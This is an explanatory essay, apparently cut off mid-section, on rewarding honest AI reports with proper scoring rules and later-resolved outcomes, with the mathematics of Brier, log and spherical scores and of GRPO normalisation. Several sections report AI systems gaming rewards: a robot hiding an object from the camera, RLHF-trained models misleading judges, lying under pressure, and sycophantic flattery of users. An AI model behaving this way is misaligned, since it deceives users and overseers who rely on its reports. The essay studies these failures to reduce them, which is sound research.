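# Proper scoring rules and later-resolved outcomes as rewards for honest AI reports

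## Why reward reports by outcomes and not by a grader's opinion

A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast based on the probability it gave to an event and whether the event happened. It is "proper" because forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Researchers now use such rules to train language models. The model states how likely an event is, the researchers find out whether it happened, and the model receives the score as its reward.

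The hope is that a model trained this way will report what it believes, even when its audience would prefer something else. More common kinds of training give only weak assurance of this because of where the reward comes from.

### How a reward trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and a rating procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. The developers then update the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training this way. The model moves toward whatever the ratings track, whether that is the truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as sounding sure.

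For some tasks, a program can rate the model's answer, for instance by running its code against tests. Most questions people ask have no such check, so the opinion of a grader, either a person or another model, sets the reward. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a "reward model" that predicts them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings.

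OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, unrelated to language, in which training on human judgements taught a system to fool its evaluators. The method worked for a simulated figure, which learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, each a choice between two video clips. But in another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators had only the camera's view and thought it was grasping the object.

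The same problem arises for statements. Suppose a model is asked whether a certain bridge will open to traffic by 1 June. A model's *credence* is the probability it assigns to a claim, and its *report* is the statement or probability it gives as its answer, which may differ from its credence. Here the model has credence 0.9 that the bridge won't open by then, but the grader believes it will. The grader gives a reward of 1 to answers he agrees with and 0 to all others, so the honest report, "it won't open", gets 0 and the dishonest report, "it will open", gets 1.

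Suppose a model gives a bridge a 0.9 probability of opening and a 0.7 probability that the grader expects it to open. If the model gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with the grader and 0 for disagreeing, saying "it will open" earns 0.7 on average, and saying "it won't" earns 0.3. Changing the model's 0.9 to 0.6 or 0.999 would not change its best report, as long as its guess about the grader stayed the same. This kind of training works as well as it does because a well-informed grader is right most of the time. Problems arise when the model knows better than the grader, which is when its report would be most useful.

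### Honest reports and truthful ones

Nobody knows yet whether the losing report in that example is true, because the bridge may open after all. A report is honest if it matches what the reporter believes and truthful if it matches the facts.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the gap between honesty and truth with a football referee who must rely on his linesmen to tell him whether a player was offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, but on this occasion they flag a player who was onside. The referee believes them, so his call is honest but wrong. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, so when they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside. His call is also honest but wrong, though better judgement on his part would have prevented the error. In the reverse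 case, a referee thinks the player was onside but calls offside because he has taken a bribe. If the player really was offside, the call is true but dishonest.

The distinction matters in practice because tests of accuracy and tests of honesty are easily mistaken for each other. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure the two separately. They asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms to establish its belief, then put it in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else, such as writing a press statement. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. Among the ten prominent models they list, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more factually accurate (a rank correlation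 of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the correlation is a poor guide to any particular successor, but it is evidence against the idea that more knowledgeable models are automatically more honest.

To reward honesty directly, developers would need to know what the model believes. This benchmark uses a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true, and that honesty has no operational definition where researchers lack such insight. A training reward therefore has to depend on something the developers can observe, and the grader's approval is one candidate.

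### What training on approval has done

The best-known experiment on this question is two years old and looks dated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, and had people judge the results under time limits of three and ten minutes. RLHF raised the judges' approval rate by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

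Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model had never received the stories. The model being trained had received them so heavily truncated that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. It had little to learn except how to sound right, because it usually couldn't work out the correct answer and the reward model couldn't check its answers. When the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller repairs, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they have not refuted the original result everywhere, but it is poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead,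 and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by its own account, made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback had probably made the problem worse. It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

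*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the loss of honesty more clearly, in a cleaner experiment. In a simulated shop, an AI assistant advised a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8b, on immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When it had been told that the feature was missing, it still made the claim 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mainly made the model less inclined to report the truth, rather than more confused about it. The training rewarded only satisfaction, which is harsher than what a commercial developer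 would use.

Reward models built for general use show a milder form of the same thing. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, correction earned more, and selecting more strongly for reward made the answers less sycophantic.

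Their mathematics explains why a small tilt matters more for some questions than others. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with the user's mistake before training, Δ the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, and β the strength of the optimisation. When β is small, training changes the share by about

β × p(1 − p) × Δ.

A positive Δ raises the share and a negative one lowers it. The middle factor is largest at p = 0.5, where the same Δ produces a shift about thirteen times as large as at p = 0.02. A biased reward therefore does the most damage on questions where the model has not settled on one answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from raters favouring supportive answers or answers that match their own beliefs. In the second case, as in the bridge example, a rater who shares the user's misconception rewards the model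 for repeating it.

Using an AI grader doesn't obviously help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the AI judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats. This is the worse kind of error for training because it rewards a wrong answer.

RLHF does not always make models less honest. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that RLHF-trained models deceived less in cooperative conversations, by as much as 70% in one about nutrition, but often deceived more in tasks such as bargaining, where deception helped them succeed. Rewarding models for a grader's approval can encourage or discourage honesty, depending on the task and on what the grader can check.

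### Scoring the report against what happened

If an infallible video review checked each of the football referee's decisions after the match, and he earned a bonus for each correct one, his best policy would be to call whatever he thought most likely, as Friedl and colleagues point out. He would sometimes lose the bonus on an honest call, but he could not expect to gain by making a different one. Nobody would need to know what he believed, because the bonus would depend only on the facts. His beliefs would matter only because they were his best guide to those facts.

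We can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. In the bridge example, a reward of 1 for being right gives "it won't open" an expected value of 0.9 and "it will" an expected value of 0.1, whatever the grader thinks.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a training method. The model receives news published up to a cutoff date and a question about a later event, and gives a probability. The question *resolves* when its answer becomes publicly known and a person or program, the *resolver*, records it. A scoring rule then turns the probability and the recorded answer into a reward. To save time, the researchers used events that had already happened and withheld the later news from the model. One question from their follow-up study, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), asked whether the Trump administration would officially announce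 before 1 March 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. The model had news up to 15 January, and the answer came from later articles.

Rewarding reports by outcomes removes the grader's belief about the answer from the reward. A model acting as judge reads the same material as the forecaster and forms a second opinion. The resolver uses evidence that the forecaster did not have. In this design it also never receives the forecast, so a persuasive forecast scores no better than a clumsy one with the same number.

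Human judgement still enters when a person, or a program a person has instructed, writes the questions. The answer to the tariff question depends on an official announcement of suspension or termination. As worded, a cut from 50% to 25% would presumably count as a No, even though many readers would say that the tariffs had eased. Another question in the same collection is whether US consumer prices will show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in a named report, so 3.9% counts as a No. The reward depends on the question's exact wording, including its deadline, and the model gets no direct practice on subjects that the question writer left out.

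The other place is the resolver. In *Future-as-Label* it was a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers discarded questions that it could not settle with high confidence. The resolver never receives the forecasts, so a model cannot earn reward by flattering it. Turtel and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, the resolver's mistakes merely add noise, but some of those mistakes may be predictable. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody could predict, from systematic ones that a model can learn. If a resolver regularly counts an official's hint as an announcement, a model trained on thousands of its verdicts can learn to expect that error, and the highest-scoring report becomes a forecast of what the resolver will record. A few systematic errors could therefore harm honesty more than many random ones.

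Outcomes also make it possible to check a forecaster's probabilities, but only over many reports. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. With many reports, one can check *calibration*, which is whether the claims given 70% come true 70% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that reports are informative or honest. Of the 965 test questions in the follow-up study, 28.5% resolved Yes, so a model that answered "28.5%" to every question would have had perfect calibration on the set and told its users nothing about any particular event. Its actual credences might also have been quite different from its answers.

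Paying for correct answers does not automatically produce honest probabilities. Wen and colleagues paid their programming judges $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for declaring 50% confidence. A judge with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty and $2 for admitting ignorance. The researchers had meant to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned readers not to treat the stated confidences as true probabilities.

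## Why the true probability is the best report

Those programming judges earned most by claiming certainty even when they knew nothing. Weather forecasters had faced similar incentives long before. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He proposed a score for probability forecasts that would give forecasters no reason to hedge.

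A scoring rule for a yes/no event consists of two formulas, one for the score if the event happens and one for the score if it doesn't. Let r be the reported probability, S(r, 1) the score if the event happens, and S(r, 0) the score if it doesn't. A forecaster with credence p then has an expected score of

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that pays everyone the same amount is proper, as Border points out in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, but it gives nobody a positive reason to be honest.

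### Why plain distance fails

Scoring a forecast by its distance from the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she loses 0.3 when it rains and 0.7 when it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she reports 1, she loses nothing when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.30. In general, if she reports r, her expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1. Under this rule, anyone whose credence is above 0.5 minimizes expected loss by reporting 1, and anyone whose credence is below 0.5 does so by reporting 0.

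This rule still rewards rounding when it is written as a payment, although it can look sensible in that form. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), considers paying a meteorologist r if it rains and 1 − r if it doesn't, so that her pay is proportional to the probability she gave to what happened. That payment is 1 minus the distance.

### Three rules that work

Squaring the distance solves the problem. The Brier score is (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a loss, so lower is better. A forecaster with credence p has an expected loss of

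p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) reflects her own uncertainty and doesn't depend on her report r. The other term, (r − p)², is the expected loss added by misreporting, and it is zero only when r = p. With a credence of 0.7, she expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

To see why squaring helps, suppose she raises her report slightly. Under plain distance, each extra point saves as much on a rainy day as it costs on a dry one, so she should keep going as long as rain is the likelier outcome. Under the Brier score, the saving on rainy days shrinks as r approaches 1, while the cost on dry days grows. The two balance when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which means r = p. (Brier's original formula added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.)

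The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome: ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The score dates back at least to *Rational Decisions* (1952), in which I. J. Good suggested it as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). As r increases, the first term rises at rate p/r and the second falls at rate (1 − p)/(1 − r). The rise is faster when r is below p and the fall is faster when r is above p, so the expected score is highest at r = p.

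The spherical score is the probability the report gave to the actual outcome, divided by √(r² + (1 − r)²). To prove that r = p is best, we can draw the credence as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow from the origin to (r, 1 − r). The division scales the report arrow to length 1, so only its direction matters. The expected score is the length of the credence arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is greatest when the arrows point the same way, which happens when r = p.

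The expected scores for a forecaster with credence 0.7 are below, with the signs of the two losses reversed so that higher is always better.

| Report | Distance | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

### The curve behind every proper rule

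There are infinitely many other proper rules, and one graph explains them all. Wu (2025) draws it for the yes/no case in *Trustworthy AI*, a dissertation on scoring rules. The horizontal axis is the forecaster's credence p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the expected score. The expected score of any fixed report is a straight line in p. For a report of 0.7, the line is p × S(0.7, 1) + (1 − p) × S(0.7, 0). Under the Brier score with its sign reversed, it runs from −0.49 at p = 0, where the forecaster is certain it won't rain, to −0.09 at p = 1, where the forecaster is certain it will.

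Every report has a line like this, and a forecaster does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at her own credence. The highest points form a curve, G(p), which gives the best expected score available at each credence p. Because the curve is formed this way from straight lines, it is *convex*, meaning it never bends downward. If the rule is proper, no other report can do better than 0.7 at p = 0.7, so the line for 0.7 must reach the curve there. That line can't rise above the curve anywhere, so it is tangent to the curve at that point.

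The argument also works in reverse, which gives a recipe for making proper rules. Draw any convex curve G. When someone reports r, draw the tangent to the curve at r. If the event happens, pay the height at which the tangent meets the right edge of the graph, and if it doesn't, pay the height at which it meets the left edge. Writing G′(r) for the slope of the curve at r, the payments are

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

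S(r, 0) = G(r) − r × G′(r).

A convex curve never dips below its tangents. At a credence of p, the expected score for reporting r is the height at p of the tangent drawn at r. The tangent drawn at p touches the curve there, and no other tangent is higher, so reporting p gives the highest expected score. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other tangent is lower at p, and the rule is strictly proper. Applied to G(p) = −p(1 − p), whose slope is 2p − 1, the recipe gives −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Applied to p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), it gives the log score.

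The picture also shows what goes wrong with plain distance. Its lines all cross at p = 0.5, so the lines for reports of 0 and 1 are the highest on their own sides, and no report in between is ever the best choice. The highest lines form a V. A reward of 1 for a correct yes or no, as in the bridge example, also produces a V. That reward gives a reason to say truthfully which outcome is more likely, but not how likely it is.

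The computer scientist John McCarthy published the general result in 1956 without a proof. He recalled in a 1981 letter that the mathematician Gleason had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weather outcomes, but that he himself had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what was wrong. Hendrickson and Buehler gave a full proof in 1971. That same year, Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, the view that probabilities express a person's degrees of belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the most general version, which covers forecasts of quantities such as rainfall or temperature as well as yes/no events.

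A proper rule stays proper when it is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it. Other seemingly harmless adjustments can make it improper. Meteorologists often convert a forecaster's average score into a "skill score" by comparing it with the score of a reference forecast, because weather is easier to predict in some places than in others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

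### Where each rule makes errors costly

Every strictly proper rule gives the true probability the highest expected score, but the rules differ in how much they penalize other reports. Wu explains this difference through the decisions people make with forecasts. Suppose someone will cancel a picnic if the chance of rain is above 30%. Changing the forecast from 50% to 60% doesn't affect her decision, but changing it from 25% to 35% does. Every proper rule can be read as the payoff of a decision-maker who acts on the forecast. For yes/no events, the rule adds up the payoffs of many people like the picnicker, each with their own threshold, and gives some thresholds more weight than others.

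The weight at each threshold is the curvature of G there, meaning how quickly G's slope changes. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 101 at q = 0.01. The spherical score instead gives nearly three times as much weight to a threshold of 0.5 as to one at 0 or 1.

Under the Brier score, reporting 0.46 with a credence of 0.50 lowers the expected score by 0.0016, and so does reporting 0.01 with a credence of 0.05. Under the log score, the first report lowers it by about 0.003 and the second by about 0.041. The two scores can differ far more for rare events. A forecaster who thinks a disaster has a chance of one in a thousand, but reports zero, expects to lose one millionth of a point under the Brier score. Under the log score her expected loss is infinite, since the logarithm of zero is minus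 infinity.

The log score is the better choice when the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters, but under it a single overconfident report can outweigh thousands of good ones. The Brier score penalizes a mistake by at most 1, but this limit also means that it barely penalizes errors about small probabilities.

### Paying for effort

So far, the forecaster has already formed her credence. Any proper rule will get an honest report of it, but as *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out, not every proper rule will get her to gather costly information first. McCarthy's 1956 paper already looked for a way to pay a weatherman that would lead him to run the same experiments his employer would have chosen, given the weatherman's costs and the employer's stakes. His solution, as his letter describes it, was in effect to sell the weatherman the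 business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

The curve G shows how much a forecaster can expect research to improve her score. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5, and an afternoon studying weather maps will move it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. Under the sign-reversed Brier score, the research raises her expected score from −0.25 to −0.21, so she will do it if the effort matters less to her than a gain of 0.04. If G were a straight line between 0.3 and 0.7, its average height at the two ends would equal its height in the middle, and the research would not raise her expected score. The more sharply G bends upward around her present credence, the more she gains from research that changes it.

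Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, makes this precise in a report on joint work with Neyman and Matt Weinberg. In their model, an expert can run as many simulations of tomorrow's weather as he likes, at a fixed cost each, and stops when the next one isn't worth the money. After n simulations, the expected gain from another is roughly

p(1 − p) × G″(p) / (2n²),

where G″ is the curvature of G. The number of simulations he runs therefore grows with the square root of the curvature, and a rule with four times the curvature buys about twice as many.

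Doubling every payment doubles the curvature, so an employer can always get more of it by paying more. To compare rules fairly, the researchers fix the expert's average pay when simulations are nearly free, and set his lowest expected pay to zero. They then rank the rules by the integral from 0 to 1 of the fourth root of p(1 − p)/G″(p), which is proportional to the expert's average error when simulations are cheap. The integral is 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.260 for the log score, so the expert's error is about 7% smaller under the log score. One other rule does better than both. These results assume that every chance of rain from 0 to 1 is equally common, which is not true of weather anywhere.

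A post on the forum LessWrong, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, shows that if the employer multiplies the log score by some number b, he pays b for each unit of information. Any study that removes an average of one unit of uncertainty raises the forecaster's expected pay by b.

Paying for effort can conflict with asking for precise probabilities. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, review earlier work on an employer who must keep every payment between 0 and 1 and who knows what sort of evidence the forecaster could collect. Under the rule that most motivates the forecaster, her expected pay plotted against her credence forms a V, with its point at the credence she starts from. In the weather-map example, this rule pays 1 if she names the right outcome and 0 if she doesn't. The afternoon's work then raises her expected pay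 from 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 under a Brier score shifted to fit the same limits. The V-shaped rule gives her five times the gain from doing the research, but the employer learns only which side of 0.5 her credence ended up on.

### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines calibration, which is how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen, and *discrimination*, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Brier's paper includes a series of 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated, because it rained on only half of the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecaster could have improved their calibration without learning anything about the weather, by saying 50% whenever he felt like saying 90%. Relabelling forecasts in this way cannot improve their discrimination.

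Take 200 questions, of which 56 turn out Yes, or 28%. One forecaster answers 0.28 every time. Another answers 0.06 on half of the questions, of which 6 turn out Yes, and 0.50 on the other half, of which 50 do. Both are perfectly calibrated. To find their Brier scores, take all the questions that received the same report r and let f be the share that turned out Yes. The algebra used above for a single forecast gives the average loss in that group as

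(r − f)² + f(1 − f).

Calibration makes the first term zero. The forecaster who always answers 0.28 has an average loss of 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.202. The other forecaster's loss is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056 on one half of the cases and 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 on the other half, which averages 0.153. The difference, 0.048, is the variance of the second forecaster's reports. Once a forecaster is calibrated, she can improve her Brier score only by moving her reports further from the average while keeping them calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting similarly, as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

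Measuring calibration alone misses this and can even reward dishonesty. The usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups the forecasts and averages the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Wu gives an example with two events whose true chances are 25% and 75%. If the forecaster honestly reports those numbers, each report forms its own group, containing one event that either happened or didn't, and the expected error is 0.375. A forecaster who says 50% for both has a single group of two events. Its frequency is exactly 50% whenever one of the two happens, so the expected error is only 0.1875. With many events of each kind, both errors shrink toward zero, and the ECE no longer distinguishes the informative forecaster from the uninformative one. The ECE is therefore a poor reward, though it is useful for diagnosis.

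### What the result assumes

The proof that honesty pays best depends on four conditions:

- The reporter maximises her expected score.
- She is certain to receive the score.
- Her report does not affect the event.
- She has nothing else at stake.

Each of the last three can fail. If a forecaster correctly predicted human extinction, nobody would be left to pay them. A forecast of a bank run can help to start one. A prize for the top forecaster encourages forecasters to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

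A forecaster who maximises her expected score cares only about the average payment, not how much it varies. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that this is the usual assumption behind scoring rules, but many people would accept a lower average in return for less risk. Liu and Saona give the example of an investor who pays an analyst 100 × [1 − (r − x)²] for a forecast of whether a project will succeed. The analyst's credence is 0.75. An honest report pays her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. If she dislikes risk enough, she will report 0.5 instead of her true credence to get the certain 75.

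Milder risk aversion produces a smaller distortion. Suppose the analyst values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. Her best report is then about 0.69 rather than 0.75. An investor who doesn't know she is risk-averse in this way will think she is less confident than she is.

If the investor does know how the analyst values money, he can adjust the payments so that their value to her follows a proper rule. For the analyst with square-root values, he would calculate the ordinary score s, between 0 and 100, and pay her s²/100 dollars. The value of that payment to her is proportional to s, so reporting 0.75 is again her best choice. He could instead leave the payments unchanged and correct her report afterwards, but this also requires knowing how she responds to risk.

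When the investor knows little about the analyst's attitude to risk, he can use her score as her percentage chance of winning $100. An honest report gives her a 93.75% chance if the project succeeds and a 43.75% chance if it fails, which is 81.25% overall. A report of 0.5 gives her 75%. She can only win or not win, so no other report is safer, and the honest one is best for her however much she dislikes risk, provided she combines the probabilities correctly. Some randomness in the reward is generally unavoidable. Liu and Saona cite a result by Nicolas Lambert that fixed payments designed to work across a broad range of attitudes to risk can generally reveal only whether an event is more likely than not.

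Basic reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward whatever earns the highest average reward, so training favours an average of 81.25 over a certain 75. Wu similarly defends treating AI systems as rational forecasters by arguing that optimisation produced them and they tend to behave rationally with respect to the quantity it optimised. The risk-neutral theorem therefore fits a training process better than it fits most people, as long as the algorithm does not rescale the score.

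## How a score becomes a training signal, and how the algorithm can spoil it

The standard form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, rescales the score. Researchers who combined it with proper scoring rules got badly overconfident models, even though the rules rewarded honest probabilities most. The overconfidence comes from a single division step, which most forecasting researchers now leave out.

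### From a question to a weight update

In the bridge example, the model receives the question with some news articles and writes several separate answers, called rollouts. Each contains some reasoning and ends with a probability. A program extracts that probability, looks up the recorded outcome and uses the scoring rule to calculate the rollout's reward.

The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward to get each rollout's *advantage*. If four rollouts report 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the bridge opens, their sign-reversed Brier scores are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04. The average is −0.135, so the advantages are −0.115, −0.025, +0.045 and +0.095. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the text of the others less likely.

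Subtracting the average reward reduces noise in the updates without distorting the incentive. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that with G rollouts, the subtraction multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G without changing its direction.

The reward depends only on the final number, but the update also affects the reasoning before it. If a rollout reaches a good number by bad reasoning, the update makes both more likely. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that forecasting agents can produce coherent reasoning that doesn't support their conclusions, and that this is hard to detect before the outcome is known.

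Developers need this indirect procedure because the probability is text that the model samples. If a model outputs its probabilities directly, as a classifier does, developers can calculate how each weight affects the score and skip the sampling. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) do this in *Narrow Decision Models* for a model that routes court documents to the right office. They also show that the two approaches are closely related. Suppose a model samples an option to which it assigned probability p, and its reward is 1 − p if the option is right and −p if it is wrong. The average reinforcement learning update is then exactly half the step that would directly reduce the Brier loss.

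### How one division rewards overconfidence

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far apart they are. This division distorts the training signal when, for example, an event has a true probability of 0.8 and two rollouts report 0.8 and 1.0.

| | Event happens (80%) | It doesn't (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
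| Reward for reporting 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Advantage of 1.0, average subtracted | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 1.0, after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The overconfident rollout beats the honest one four times out of five. Under the Brier score this doesn't pay, because its one loss is nine times as large as each of its wins. But the standard deviation is 0.02 when the event happens and 0.18 when it doesn't, so dividing by it makes every win and loss the same size. The overconfident rollout now has an expected advantage of +0.6, and the honest one −0.6. (A real question resolves only once, so these averages are over many questions that look alike to the model.)

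*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two rollouts, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The report closer to the outcome gets the same advantage however much closer it is. This creates the same incentive as scoring by plain distance, which is to report 1 if the event is more likely than not and 0 otherwise.

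The division does less harm in mathematics, where a given answer to a problem is always right or always wrong. Rescaling the rewards for one problem changes how strongly that problem affects the weights, but not which answers are favoured. In forecasting, the best report depends on the size of the gains when the event happens relative to the losses when it doesn't, and the division removes that information.

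Larger groups preserve more information about the size of the rewards, but they don't solve the problem. Let p be the true probability, σ₁ the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation when it doesn't. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend Bereket and Leskovec's analysis and show that, in a large group, the division pushes reports toward a distorted target instead of p:

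(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

A different proper rule won't help, as the curve G from the previous section shows. Raising a report r slightly changes the reward by (1 − r) × G″(r) if the event happens and by −r × G″(r) if it doesn't. When a group's reports are all close to r, σ₁/σ₀ is therefore (1 − r)/r under any smooth proper rule. With that ratio in the formula, the odds of the distorted target are the odds of p multiplied by the odds of r. If the true probability is 0.8 and the model has learned to report 0.8, the target's odds are 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 0.94. Once the reports reach 0.94, the target moves to 0.98, and so on towards 1.

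Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simple simulation. They made up 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own chance of a Yes, and trained a minimal model whose only output was a number from 0.01 to 0.99. With the log score as its reward, standard GRPO drove the reports to 0.99 for every category where the chance of a Yes was above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category where it was below. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division.

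They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells, using real laboratory results. On genes held back from training, the ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide, did as well as the version without the division. Accuracy, which counts only whether the model was on the right side of 50%, was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

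For questions with more than two possible outcomes, Ye and colleagues prove that the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments, it again produced overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. With the log score as the reward, the trained model's Brier loss (on the original 0 to 2 scale) was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model's loss was 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. The two trained models picked the right outcome about equally often.

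*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also drops the division when it uses a Brier reward, on the grounds that dividing can turn small differences between rewards into extreme updates.

### An early test on real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (May 2025) encountered the same overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, with the negative Brier score as the reward. They presented the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because the model could have memorized the outcomes on a second pass.

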